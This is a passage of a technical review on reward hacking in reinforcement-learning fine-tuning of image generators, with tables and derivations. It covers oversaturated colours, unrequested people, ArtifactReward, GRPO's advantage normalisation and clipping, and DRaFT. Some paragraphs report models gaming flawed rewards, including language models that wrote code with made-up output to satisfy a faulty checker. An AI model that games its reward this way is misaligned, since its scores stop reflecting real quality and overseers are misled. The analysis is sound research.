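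In the table, GPT-4o rated the ORM images slightly more realistic than those of the untrained generator, which fits less well with the description of them as unrealistic. The combined run also gained on all three measures. Some of these differences are small, and the judge may have missed defects that people would notice.

### Malformed objects

Hong and colleagues found that objects were often physically wrong in all four runs, such as tennis rackets with impossible shapes, people with duplicated limbs, or things whose outlines ran into each other. For the prompt "a photo of a person right of a bear", one result was a human body with a bear's head. An object detector might well find both a person and a bear in it.

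To test whether the rewards could detect these defects, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, and human annotators had judged that only one contained artifacts. A scorer received 1 point for giving the clean image the higher score and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
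| HPS v2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward (VLM judge) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |

With 202 pairs, a scorer choosing at random would pick the unflawed image in about 43% to 57% of them, 95% of the time. HPS and DeQA are within that range. The aesthetic scorer and MANIQA are slightly below it, so they tended to favour the flawed image in these pairs. MANIQA and DeQA are meant to measure image quality, but they detect this failure poorly.

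Grounding DINO and ORM have similar accuracy to HPS for a different reason. They gave both images the same score in more than 70% of the pairs. When they scored the images differently, they were usually right, in 46 of 59 cases for Grounding DINO and 39 of 53 for ORM. In GRPO, two images with equal rewards get equal advantages, so the generator isn't penalised for a malformed racket as long as the detector still recognises a racket. HPS gave the two images different scores in every pair, but apparently for reasons other than the flaws. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", it gave the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290. ORM also scored the flawed image higher, at 1.00 against 0.60, and Grounding DINO gave both 0.9.

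The paired images can also differ in colour or composition, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of a defect, but it does show that a serious defect is often too weak a signal to outweigh these differences. The test also doesn't establish whether RL created the artifacts or merely failed to remove them. Hong and colleagues write that RL produces them, but their results for the 7B model support a more cautious claim, that none of the rewards effectively reduced them.

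### ArtifactReward

Their remedy is an extra reward that looks only for such defects. ArtifactReward shows the image to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose VLM, and asks whether it contains unrealistic artifacts. The score comes from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

ArtifactReward = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If the VLM assigns 0.6 to "no" and 0.2 to "yes", the image scores 0.75.

Hong and colleagues did not retrain the VLM. They improved the wording of the question with automatic prompt optimisation, which repeats a short cycle:

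1. Run the current prompts on images that people have labelled as clean or flawed.
2. Collect the images on which a prompt led to the wrong answer.
3. Have a language model explain these mistakes and write revised prompts.
4. Keep the prompts that make the correct labels most probable.

The VLM's original prompt was a one-line question about whether anything in the image looked unrealistic. An optimised version contains instructions to check for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to disregard deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements. Without the instruction to disregard style, the reward could penalise a correctly drawn cartoon for not being photorealistic.

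ArtifactReward gave the clean image the higher score in 161 of the 202 pairs and tied on two, for an accuracy of 80%. That figure may be too high, because Hong and colleagues tuned the prompt on roughly 200 labelled samples and do not describe keeping those samples out of the 202 test pairs. The inflation is probably modest, since a few sentences of instructions cannot store the labels for hundreds of images. Still, any overlap would mean the prompt was tuned partly on the test images, an advantage none of the other scorers had.

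The training results are better evidence because other judges scored them. For Janus-Pro-1B, adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism on WISE from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered aesthetics from 0.61 to 0.55. The researchers attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour. For the 7B model, realism rose from 0.47 to 0.66, above the untrained generator's 0.55, while aesthetics fell from 0.65 to 0.58. Realism also rose in the other three 7B runs, to between 0.63 and 0.65.

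A second benchmark, EvalAlign, uses a multimodal model to rate how faithfully images depict reality. Untrained Janus-Pro-1B scored 0.76. Training with the four original rewards gave scores of 0.76 to 0.78, and adding ArtifactReward raised them to between 0.88 and 0.93. Existing rewards seem to have depended very little on how faithfully the images depicted reality, as expected from the many ties.

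ArtifactReward helped much less with prompt-following than with artifacts. The 7B model's consistency on WISE was 0.434 before any RL, 0.416 after training with HPS alone, and 0.426 with HPS and ArtifactReward together. ArtifactReward is a VLM's answer to a question about realism, and its evaluation relied largely on other models answering similar questions, so defects that VLMs generally overlook could survive both training and evaluation.

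### The same marks on other generators

In *E-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the flow model FLUX.1-dev on HPS alone with six variants of GRPO, including their own. As with Janus-Pro, the images became overly saturated. Faces or humanoid shapes also appeared in scenes whose prompts did not mention people.

All six variants raised HPS and lowered the CLIP score for matching the prompt. Variants with larger HPS gains had equal or larger CLIP drops. DanceGRPO, the mildest, took HPS from 0.311 to 0.353 and CLIP from 0.388 to 0.375. E-GRPO, the strongest, took HPS to 0.391 and CLIP to 0.355. The trade-off therefore seems to come from the reward, while the algorithm mainly determines how far the generator moves along it. Part of the CLIP drop may occur because CLIP tends to give richly detailed images lower scores and HPS encourages rich detail, though an unrequested face is a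 real departure from the prompt.

HPSv3 is built on a VLM but still has this problem. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) shows HPSv3 scoring a colour image above a black-and-white one when the prompt asked for black and white. The paper trains a policy to choose sampling settings, and the policy picked up the same bias. It learned to ignore small but important prompt details, and its images won more comparisons under HPSv3 but lost more under Gemini. *FAIL* (2026) reports that training on HPSv3 through its gradient also produces oversaturated images with unnatural fine-grained patterns.

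PickScore has the opposite effect, at least in inpainting, where a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) compared generators tuned with different reward models. HPS v2 and PickScore are both trained on human choices between images, but HPS v2 led to bright light, vivid colours and complex compositions, while PickScore led to dim light, muted colours and simple compositions.

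The effect of a biased reward also depends on the model being trained. An earlier version of that study, *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), tuned two inpainting models. BrushNet already produced vibrant images, so PickScore's bias towards muted ones suited it. FLUX.1 Fill produced plain images and gave pleasing results when trained with HPS v2. A biased reward can thus correct a generator that errs in the opposite direction, so early training may bring real improvement, but the bias continues to affect training after the colours are right.

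The loss of variety is harder to see in a single picture. Chen, Hu and colleagues call it "preference mode collapse" in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, and give examples of generators that settle on a single style or overexpose nearly everything. Overexposure might be a reasonable artistic choice for one picture, but a generator that overexposes every picture has lost most of its usefulness.

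### Added people and a drift towards animation

Most current generators work on a latent, a compressed version of the image that a separate decoder turns into pixels. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiNa-LRM, a reward model that scores the latent directly. It adapts Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, to score images, and was trained on about 800,000 of the human comparisons collected for HPSv3. On four test sets it matched human choices 71.5% of the time on average, against 74.8% for HPSv3.

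They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on DiNa-LRM with a faster version of Flow-GRPO, keeping PickScore as the held-out gold scorer. Each step used 32 prompts with 18 images apiece. Both scores rose at first. Later, PickScore stalled or fell while the DiNa-LRM score levelled off or fluctuated. Someone watching only the DiNa-LRM score might have mistaken this for ordinary convergence.

By step 780, after roughly 450,000 images, the generator sometimes put people into scenes whose prompts did not mention them. Liu, Yang and colleagues had noticed that DiNa-LRM tended to give images with people higher scores, and such a bias can lead the generator to add them. If 3 of the 18 images for a landscape prompt happen to contain a hiker and score slightly higher than the rest, the update makes hikers more likely in the next batch.

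Training against either HPS or DiNa-LRM added people to images, possibly because the annotators whose choices trained these reward models liked seeing people in pictures. None of these experiments tests that explanation.

The other habit was a drift towards anime and illustration whenever the prompt did not specify a realistic or photographic image. This failure is subtler because an illustration is an acceptable response to such a prompt. The harm is that users who leave the style open almost always get the same style.

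Style does not always drift in this direction. When Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained FLUX.2 on a mixture of rewards, its images shifted towards cinematic photorealism, even when the prompt named an illustrator's style, and gained unrequested, garbled lettering. A developer who checks for only one symptom, such as saturated colour, could miss a shift in the other direction.

Because DiNa-LRM scores latents, it may also give too little weight to defects visible only in the pixels. Liu, Yang and colleagues raise this as a limitation and suggest adding a check on the decoded image. They also report that the model tends to prefer an attractive image that departs slightly from the prompt to a plainer one that follows it exactly, and they recommend pairing it with a scorer that specialises in matching images to text.

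### Lost detail

Rewards that only check content can damage images by removing things, as in the flat scenes from Grounding DINO and ORM. When Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained on a checklist of prompt requirements alone, the images lost detail and sometimes the requested style and scenery.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compares two rewards for virtual try-on, where the generator has to show a person wearing a particular garment, and finds that the form of the reward determined how the images went wrong. With a reward based on pass/fail criteria, the generator blurred the fabric, probably because a blurred pattern has fewer visible errors that could fail a criterion. With a single overall score instead, the generator raised saturation and contrast, which made the images striking but could misrepresent the garment.

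A third design required an explicit list of errors in each image. The lists differed dramatically between nearly identical images, and image quality fell early in training. This looks more like the effect of random error than of systematic bias, since the generator had no stable target to exploit or learn from.

The table below matches each reward to its symptoms. For HPS, Grounding DINO and ORM, the test on 202 pairs measured one of the blind spots directly. Most of the other entries in the last column were inferred from the images.

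| Reward | What the images show after training | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Large JPEG file size | Noise in place of a picture | Everything about the content |
| LLaVA's report, for counting prompts | The number written as text, with the wrong number of animals | The difference between a written number and a count |
| LAION aesthetics predictor | Drawings in place of naturalistic images | Whether an artistic style suits the request |
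| HPS v2 | Saturated colour, dramatic light, busy backgrounds, unrequested faces | Realism, object shape and position |
| HPSv3 | Attractive images that miss small details of the prompt, oversaturation | Requirements that make an image less striking |
| PickScore, in inpainting | Dim light, muted colour, simple compositions | Whether the scene calls for brightness or detail |
| Grounding DINO or ORM | Plain, centred scenes with duplicated or distorted objects | Object shape, setting and variety |
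| DiNa-LRM | Added people, drift towards animation | Whether the prompt calls for a person, variety of style, perhaps pixel-level defects |
| Pass/fail criteria, in virtual try-on | Blurred fabric and washed-out patterns | Fine texture |
| One overall score, in virtual try-on | Raised saturation and contrast | The garment's actual appearance |

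## How scoring errors pass into group-based policy updates

GRPO receives one score per image, which includes the reward model's error. Some errors change what the generator draws, while others, sometimes much larger, have almost no effect. The effect depends mainly on whether the error correlates with something the generator can learn to do more often. Details of the algorithm can also give a small error too much influence.

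### When an error steers training

Write the proxy reward of an image x as

R(x) = R*(x) + e(x)

where R* is the true reward and e is the error. Each image also has a direction g(x), the small change to the generator's weights that raises that image's probability fastest (formally, the gradient of its log-probability). The average update for a prompt is the mean of R(x)·g(x) over the images the generator produces. On its own, g(x) averages to zero, because making some images more likely makes others less likely. When one factor of a product averages to zero, the mean of the product is a covariance, so the update splits in two:

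average update = Cov(R*, g) + Cov(e, g)

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) works out the covariance form for language models, but the form does not depend on text. The first covariance improves the images, while the second makes the image model learn from the reward model's mistakes.

Suppose a single weight controls how often a generator uses vivid colours, and the generator currently uses them in a share p of its images. The average update to that weight is p(1 − p) times the difference in reward between vivid and muted images. If the true reward is 0.04 lower for vivid images than for muted ones, but the reward model scores vivid images 0.10 too high, the difference used in training is +0.06. At p = 0.2, the true reward contributes −0.0064 to the update and the error contributes +0.0160, so vivid colours become more common even though they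 make the images worse.

The factor p(1 − p) explains why a rare error can stay hidden for a long time. An error on images the generator never makes has no effect. If one image in 1,000 is vivid, the factor is about 0.001 and the weight barely moves. The factor grows as vivid images become more common and peaks at 0.25, when they make up half the total.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each image's reward, so an error that is the same for every image generated from a prompt cancels out. A reward model could overrate all landscapes by 0.3 without affecting the policy update, because GRPO compares landscapes only with other landscapes for the same prompt.

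Random error has zero covariance with every direction on average, so it slows training without biasing it. It also raises the group's standard deviation, and dividing by this larger number shrinks the true part of every advantage. If the random error varies as much as the true reward does, the standard deviation rises by a factor of √2 and the true part shrinks by 29%.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested how random scoring errors affect training for image generation by flipping each pairwise result in Pref-GRPO with a probability of 10%. On UniGenBench, their benchmark for following prompts, the generator scored 61.3 before training, 69.5 after normal training and 67.9 after training with the flipped results, which kept about four fifths of the gain.

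The clearest comparison of random and systematic errors comes from language models. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimals and introduced errors into an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors delayed learning, but the models ended up about as accurate as those trained with the perfect checker. Systematically rejecting correct answers in a certain format also only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format.

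Accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the checker accepted anything close to the right answer, nearly all wrong answers passed by about step 50 and progress stopped. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write code with made-up output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stayed below its normal level but did not collapse, because the models could add the word and still do the arithmetic. Image rewards have similar cases. A model can add extra saturation and still draw the scene correctly, but it may write the requested number into a picture instead of drawing the right number of animals.

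The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of such studies, reaches the same conclusion but adds that random errors also lower the final result when training has a fixed budget and a KL penalty. The size of this drop depends strongly on the model.

An error's effect depends less on its size than on where it puts an image relative to the others in its group. Suppose the average proxy reward is 0.6, and a garbled image that deserves 0.1 gets 0.4. Its reward is still below average, so training makes the image less likely. The same error of 0.3 would lift a mediocre image from 0.5 to 0.8, and training would reinforce it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) derives the general pattern, which is that a wrong reward below the initial average usually does little harm unless the output was in fact one of the best.

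*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives a formula for the true gain from a related method, in which a policy imitates its own successes. If a proxy decides what counts as a success, the gain equals the covariance of the true and proxy advantages, divided by the average proxy reward. With the proxy written as true reward plus error, that covariance is

Var(R*) + Cov(R*, e)

A biased reward therefore still helps while the generator's images differ a lot in true quality. Once training has removed the obvious faults, the variance in true quality, Var(R*), is smaller, and a negative covariance between error and quality can outweigh it. This reasoning applies to a different algorithm, but it may also explain why the true reward often rises before it falls under GRPO.

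### The illusory advantage

Wang, Li and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. When they used HPS v2 as the reward, its score kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated and collapsed around step 160. With UnifiedReward, a VLM that scores single images, the score also rose, and the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

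One proposed cause of reward hacking in GRPO is "illusory advantage". Reward models often give similar images almost the same score, and GRPO then divides each score's difference from the group mean by a very small standard deviation. Take four images with scores of 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.304. The mean is 0.3025 and the standard deviation is 0.00112, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give the same advantages, although the differences between them are 100 times as large.

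Dividing by each group's standard deviation changes how much the group contributes to the update. Suppose the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 0.001 in every group. In a group whose true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.01, the error makes up 1% of the score variance. In a group of near-identical images whose true rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.001, it makes up half. Without the division, the first group's score differences would be about seven times as large as the second's and would dominate the update. The division gives both groups equal weight, which increases the influence of the groups with the least reliable rankings.

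The division magnifies score differences but does not determine which way they push the images. Random differences would mostly cancel out even when magnified, so a steady drift towards darkness or saturation requires a consistent bias in the scores. HPS v2 gave more tightly clustered scores than UnifiedReward and failed earlier, as expected if the division magnifies small differences, but the two reward models also have different biases, which could explain the result. A more direct test would be to keep the same scores and omit the division, as the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO does for language models.

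### What win rates change

Pref-GRPO rewards each image by its win rate against the rest of its group. UnifiedReward-Think, a VLM that generates reasoning before its choice, compares the images in pairs. Eight images need 28 comparisons. In a test with four prompts per step, pairwise comparison raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds with eight images per prompt, and from 5 to 22 seconds with 16.

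UniGenBench has 600 prompts, each with one to five specific requirements that Gemini 2.5 Pro checks. In a sample of 400 checks, Gemini's answers matched the majority of human annotators 83% of the time.

| Training reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPS v2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
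| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Training with Pref-GRPO gave a UniGenBench score 5.84 points higher than training on UnifiedReward scores. The largest gains were in lettering (from 34.4 to 47.1) and prompts that require logical reasoning (from 32.1 to 44.1). Held-out scorers can also fail to reveal reward hacking. In the HPS v2 run, ImageReward and the aesthetic score both rose above their starting values, even though the images were oversaturated and followed the prompts less well.

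The wider spread of win rates, which Wang, Li and colleagues list as one of the method's benefits, can't explain the improvement because normalisation removes the extra spread. Four images in a strict order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.373, so the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A group of nearly identical images still produces a full-sized update whenever the judge puts them in a strict order.

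Win rates limit the influence of outliers. If the scores are 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.350, the advantages computed directly from them are −0.63, −0.58, −0.53 and 1.73. The top image dominates the update, and the second-best image gets a negative advantage. With win rates, the top image gets 1.34 and the second-best 0.45. The effect is stronger in larger groups. In a group of 24, a single extreme score can give an advantage of up to 4.80, while the highest win rate in a strict ranking gives 1.66. Limiting the advantage helps if the extreme score is an error, but it also weakens the signal from an exceptional image. Win rates don't correct a consistent bias, so if a judge always prefers the darker image, the darkest image still has a win rate of 1.

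A pairwise judge can contradict itself, which may be useful because images it is uncertain about can end up tied. Single scores always put images with different scores in a consistent order, however small the gaps. But suppose a pairwise judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to D. Then A, B and C each have a win rate of 2/3 and get the same advantage of 0.58, and only D, the clearly worse image, gets a different one. How often this happens in Pref-GRPO would depend on how consistent the judge is.

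The fourth row of the table uses the same UnifiedReward scores as the third but converts them into win rates, which separates the effect of win rates from that of the judge. This change alone greatly reduced the drift towards dark images but added only 0.70 points on UniGenBench. Switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.14. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the main stabilising factor, and the images support this for the dark drift. Most of the gain in prompt following, however, came from the new judge. It both compares images directly and reasons in writing, and the experiment doesn't test these separately, so it is unclear which helped more.

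Relative rewards also don't show when every image in a group is bad. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Step Back to Move Forward* that GRPO reinforces images that are merely better than the rest of a poor group, especially early in training. If three images score 0.1 and one scores 0.2, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73. Win rates have the same problem, since the least bad image still beats all the others. To get better images into the group, Wu and colleagues take one denoising step with strong prompt guidance for some images, undo it with weaker guidance, and then continue as usual. They also train the generator to reach the corrected state directly.

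### Clipping that restrains only one side

GRPO clips the probability ratio ρ to limit how much a single batch can change the generator. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *GRPO-Guard* that, in flow models, clipping hardly ever affects images that score above their group's average.

The cause lies in the bell curve from which a flow model draws each step. Call its preset width s. After an update, the network predicts a slightly different centre. Let Δ be the old centre minus the new one, and ε the random noise that produced the step. Then

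log ρ = −‖Δ‖² / (2s²) − Δ·ε / s

The first term is always negative, because any move takes the centre away from the point around which the old steps were drawn. The second is equally likely to be positive or negative and averages zero. If d = ‖Δ‖/s is the distance moved in units of the width, log ρ has a mean of −d²/2 and a standard deviation of d. The ratio therefore exceeds 1 about 48% of the time at d = 0.1, but only 16% of the time at d = 2. Because the distance adds up over the thousands of numbers in a latent, d can be large even when each number hardly changes.

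The average log-ratio is negative for any policy whose probabilities have changed, including a language model's, although Wang, Liang and colleagues present this as a difference between flow models and language models. The dependence on s is particular to flow models, and it makes both the shift and the spread of the ratios vary from one denoising step to the next.

Clipping applies to an image with a positive advantage only when ρ rises above 1 + ε, and to an image with a negative advantage only when ρ falls below 1 − ε. Here ε is the clipping limit, not the noise. If most ratios fall, clipping limits updates away from low-scoring images but almost never limits updates towards high-scoring ones. The *GRPO-Guard* supplement reports that in Flow-GRPO the share of steps clipped at the upper limit stayed at zero throughout training. Clipping at the lower limit was common, but only at the last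 denoising step.

An image that owes its high score to an error has a positive advantage like any other, so nothing restrains the updates that reinforce it. GRPO-Guard tries to restore the limit in two stages:

1. It adds the missing average back to the log-ratio and multiplies the result by s. This leaves −Δ·ε, which averages to zero and no longer has s in the denominator, so one clipping range can work for every step.
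2. It divides each step's loss by the length of the step. In Flow-GRPO, the gradients at different steps differ in size by a factor of about 20, with the largest at low noise. GRPO-Guard reduces the factor to about 2.5.

The researchers compared each method with and without the repair after the same number of training steps. Their gold score is the average of HPS v2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the untrained generator scores 1.00.

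| Generator and proxy reward | Proxy, original method | Proxy, GRPO-Guard | Gold, original method | Gold, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, lettering | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
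| FLUX.1-dev, lettering | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard's proxy scores are almost equal to those of the original methods, so it did not protect the images simply by learning less of the reward. During training, the original methods' gold scores fall sharply as their proxy scores rise, while GRPO-Guard's gold scores fall much less. In the lettering task, Flow-GRPO gradually filled the images with text until the rest of the scene was gone, whereas GRPO-Guard kept the scene. People who compared 100 pairs of images also clearly preferred the quality of GRPO-Guard's.

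Some of GRPO-Guard's benefit could come from gentler training, because its Stable Diffusion runs used a learning rate of 0.0001, compared with 0.0003 for Flow-GRPO, although the rates are hard to compare because the two methods scale their gradients differently. An ablation on the lettering task supports the proposed mechanism more directly. Correcting the average ratio alone greatly reduced the fall in the gold score, and evening out the spread between steps reduced it further. GRPO-Guard also beat Flow-GRPO when both used a KL penalty. *UniGRPO* (2026) has since adopted GRPO-Guard's ratio correction for a generator that reasons in text before generating an image.

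The repair slows reward hacking but doesn't remove its cause, because clipping depends on how much more likely a step has become, not on whether its score was deserved. On GenEval, the Stable Diffusion generator still lost 11% of its gold score. With PickScore as the reward, the gold score rose even for Flow-GRPO, whose images had distorted bodies and nearly identical faces across different seeds, so the scores didn't reflect the damage. Wang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't eliminate hacking that comes from the reward model's own faults.

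### Noise in the scored images

The training algorithm can also cause scoring errors by giving the reward model damaged images. GRPO needs random variation between images, so Flow-GRPO adds fresh noise at every denoising step. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (Wang and Yu, 2025) shows that Flow-GRPO removes too little of the old noise to offset the noise it adds. The finished training images are visibly grainy, and reward models for beauty or human preference often misjudge them.

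In flow matching, the noise level after a step should equal the time t′ at which the step ends. Flow-GRPO's step, of length Δt from time t, leaves a level of

√( (t′ − σ²Δt/(2t))² + σ²Δt )

where σ is the strength of the added noise. This exceeds t′ whenever σ is above zero. With ten equal steps and Flow-GRPO's usual noise setting of 0.7, the final step should end at a noise level of 0 but ends at about 0.08. More steps would reduce the excess, but they would also make training slower.

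Liu and colleagues found that lowering the noise to 0.1 gave too little variety and slowed learning, while too much noise ruined the images and made training fail.

Grain left by the sampler's noise has no effect on the update if it changes every score in a group equally, and it acts mostly as random error if it varies by chance. It becomes a systematic error if the reward model favours grain and the generator can influence how much of it remains. The generator could then learn to add grain-like detail of its own, which would still appear in normal use, when the sampler adds no noise.

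Wang and Yu's sampler, CPS, keeps the total noise at its scheduled level. At each step, the network's prediction separates the current image into a clean image x̂₀ and noise x̂₁. The next image is

(1 − t′)·x̂₀ + t′·cos(ηπ/2)·x̂₁ + t′·sin(ηπ/2)·ε

where ε is fresh noise and η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the noise is new. The squares of the sine and cosine add up to 1, so the total is always t′. For η = 0.5 and t′ = 0.4, the old and new noise each have a strength of 0.28 and together make 0.40.

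Training with CPS raised FLUX.1-dev's final PickScore from 23.90 to 24.25 and FLUX.1-schnell's HPS v2 score from 0.364 to 0.377. Both samplers reached 0.97 on GenEval. This fits the explanation, since an object detector can probably recognise a cup through light grain, while a preference scorer responds to the whole surface of the image.

All of these figures are proxy rewards, however, and cleaner measurements don't correct a reward model's preferences. Wang and Yu acknowledge that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better image. Images from models trained with PickScore still gained texture, and those from models trained with HPS v2 gained fine detail and stronger light and shadow. Wang and Yu describe the excess detail as a way of hacking the reward. Sampler noise is therefore at most one source of this bias.

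*PRECISE* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that CPS also has an error. CPS builds each step around the predicted clean image, which is an average of all the images the noisy one could still become, and this makes the results less varied than they should be. The paper's sampler keeps that average fixed within a step but calculates how the fresh noise changes everything else. It matched the best reward of earlier samplers in 13% to 53% less training time and remained competitive on scorers not used in training.

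### One reward for every denoising step

GRPO assigns the finished image's advantage to every denoising step. If an image has an advantage of +1.41, training reinforces the early steps that determined its composition as strongly as the late steps that determined its texture, even if only the composition was good.

When the random noise at a step doesn't affect the reward, the covariance between them is zero, so the undeserved credit cancels out over many images. It therefore doesn't create a bias, but it does add random error and slow learning.

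*Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that repeating the final reward encourages reward hacking. By the late steps, the main structure is fixed and training can only amplify details. If a reward model overvalues detail, training could easily raise the reward by amplifying detail in those steps. Flow-GRPO's gradients are largest at low noise, which would make this even easier.

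The SGPO method divides denoising into three stages according to the amount of noise and how fast the predicted image's match with the prompt is changing. The early stage rewards moving away from the starting noise, the middle stage uses the preference reward and a bonus for exploration, and the late stage favours stable convergence. The researchers trained on an aesthetic score and compared methods at the same value of that score, to rule out the possibility that SGPO had simply optimised less. SGPO did better overall on measures of fidelity, diversity and richness. But it changes several things at once, so the result doesn't show that the repeated reward caused the hacking.

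Other methods estimate how much each step contributed. Liu, He and Li describe DenseGRPO, which predicts a finished image from each intermediate one, scores the predictions and rewards each step for the change in score. If the score rises from 0.50 to 0.56 during a step, that step gets a reward of 0.06. But reward models are trained on finished images. ImageReward gave uniformly low scores to the images that Xu and colleagues predicted from early steps, so the rewards for early steps may be almost entirely error.

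TreeGRPO scores only finished images. It splits one partly denoised image into several branches, finishes each and compares the final rewards. The branches share everything before the split, so any difference in reward must come from later steps. G²RPO adds noise at only one randomly chosen step and makes the others deterministic, so differences in reward can be attributed to that step.

Methods that treat denoising steps according to their importance can speed up training considerably, but they can also bring on reward hacking sooner. In *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026), a method with step-level rewards needed about 700 training steps to match the reward that Flow-GRPO reached after about 2,300, and the researchers saw no sign of reward hacking in the images. But when Wang, Liang and colleagues tested the step weighting from TempFlow-GRPO,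 the proxy score rose much faster than with ordinary Flow-GRPO, and the gold score began to fall much earlier.

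## Training directly on the reward model's gradient

Methods such as ReFL pass the reward model's gradient back through the image into the generator's weights. This can train the generator very quickly, but the gradient pushes it towards images that the reward model overrates as readily as towards better images.

### From ReFL to DRaFT

Xu and colleagues report that always backpropagating through the final denoising step made training very unstable, so ReFL uses a randomly chosen late step. People preferred images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained with ReFL on ImageReward to those from the original model in 58.8% of comparisons on real users' prompts.

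Later in 2023, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, introduced DRaFT, which scores the finished image instead of an early prediction of it. If x₀ is the finished image and θ the generator's weights, the update follows

∂r/∂θ = (∂r/∂x₀) · (∂x₀/∂θ)

The first factor comes from the reward model and measures how each pixel affects the score. The second comes from the generator and measures how each weight affects each pixel.

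With 50 denoising steps, computing the second factor means backpropagating through the network 50 times, and the gradients tend to explode. DRaFT-K therefore backpropagates through only the last K steps. DRaFT-LV uses only the last step, but it also adds fresh noise to copies of the finished image, denoises them and includes their gradients, which reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. Training raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's HPS v2 score from 0.270 to 0.303 with backpropagation through all 50 steps, 0.347 with only the last step and 0.354 with DRaFT-LV. Clark and colleagues trained only small add-on matrices (LoRA), not the full network, which may be why using only the last step worked for them and not for Xu and colleagues.

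On the LAION aesthetic score, DRaFT learned more than 200 times as fast as Black and colleagues' reinforcement learning method. The images improved at first, then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture. Applying dropout to the aesthetic scorer during training, which randomly switched off as much as 95% of it, did not prevent this. Rewarding differences between images restored some variety but made the pictures overly stylised. In a separate test, with HPS v2 as the reward and PickScore as the held-out scorer, shrinking the LoRA weights after training limited reward hacking better than a KL penalty or early stopping.

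### Small changes that add up

For a small change δ to an image x, the score is approximately

r(x + δ) ≈ r(x) + Σ gᵢ·δᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i. If no value may change by more than ε, the largest gain comes from moving every value by ε in the direction that raises the score:

largest gain ≈ ε · Σ |gᵢ|

A 512 × 512 image with three colour channels has 786,432 values. Suppose the average size of the gradient is 0.00001 per value and ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of ε is about 2.5 of the usual 256 brightness levels, which is hard to see. The gain is then 786,432 × 0.00001 × 0.01, or about 0.08.

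The gradient in this example is assumed, but a gain of 0.08 would be very large for HPS. In Clark and colleagues' results, the much larger generator SDXL scored only 0.008 above Stable Diffusion 1.4, and DRaFT-LV's entire gain from training was 0.084. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 50 images for each of three prompts partway through a training run. The HPS scores for each prompt had a standard deviation of only 0.007 to 0.01.

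The gain is so large because hundreds of thousands of tiny effects push the score the same way. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If all the gradients were equally large, changing each value by 0.01 in a random direction would typically move the score by about 0.00009, nearly 900 times less. A method that uses only scores is therefore unlikely to find the right pattern by chance, whereas the gradient gives it immediately.

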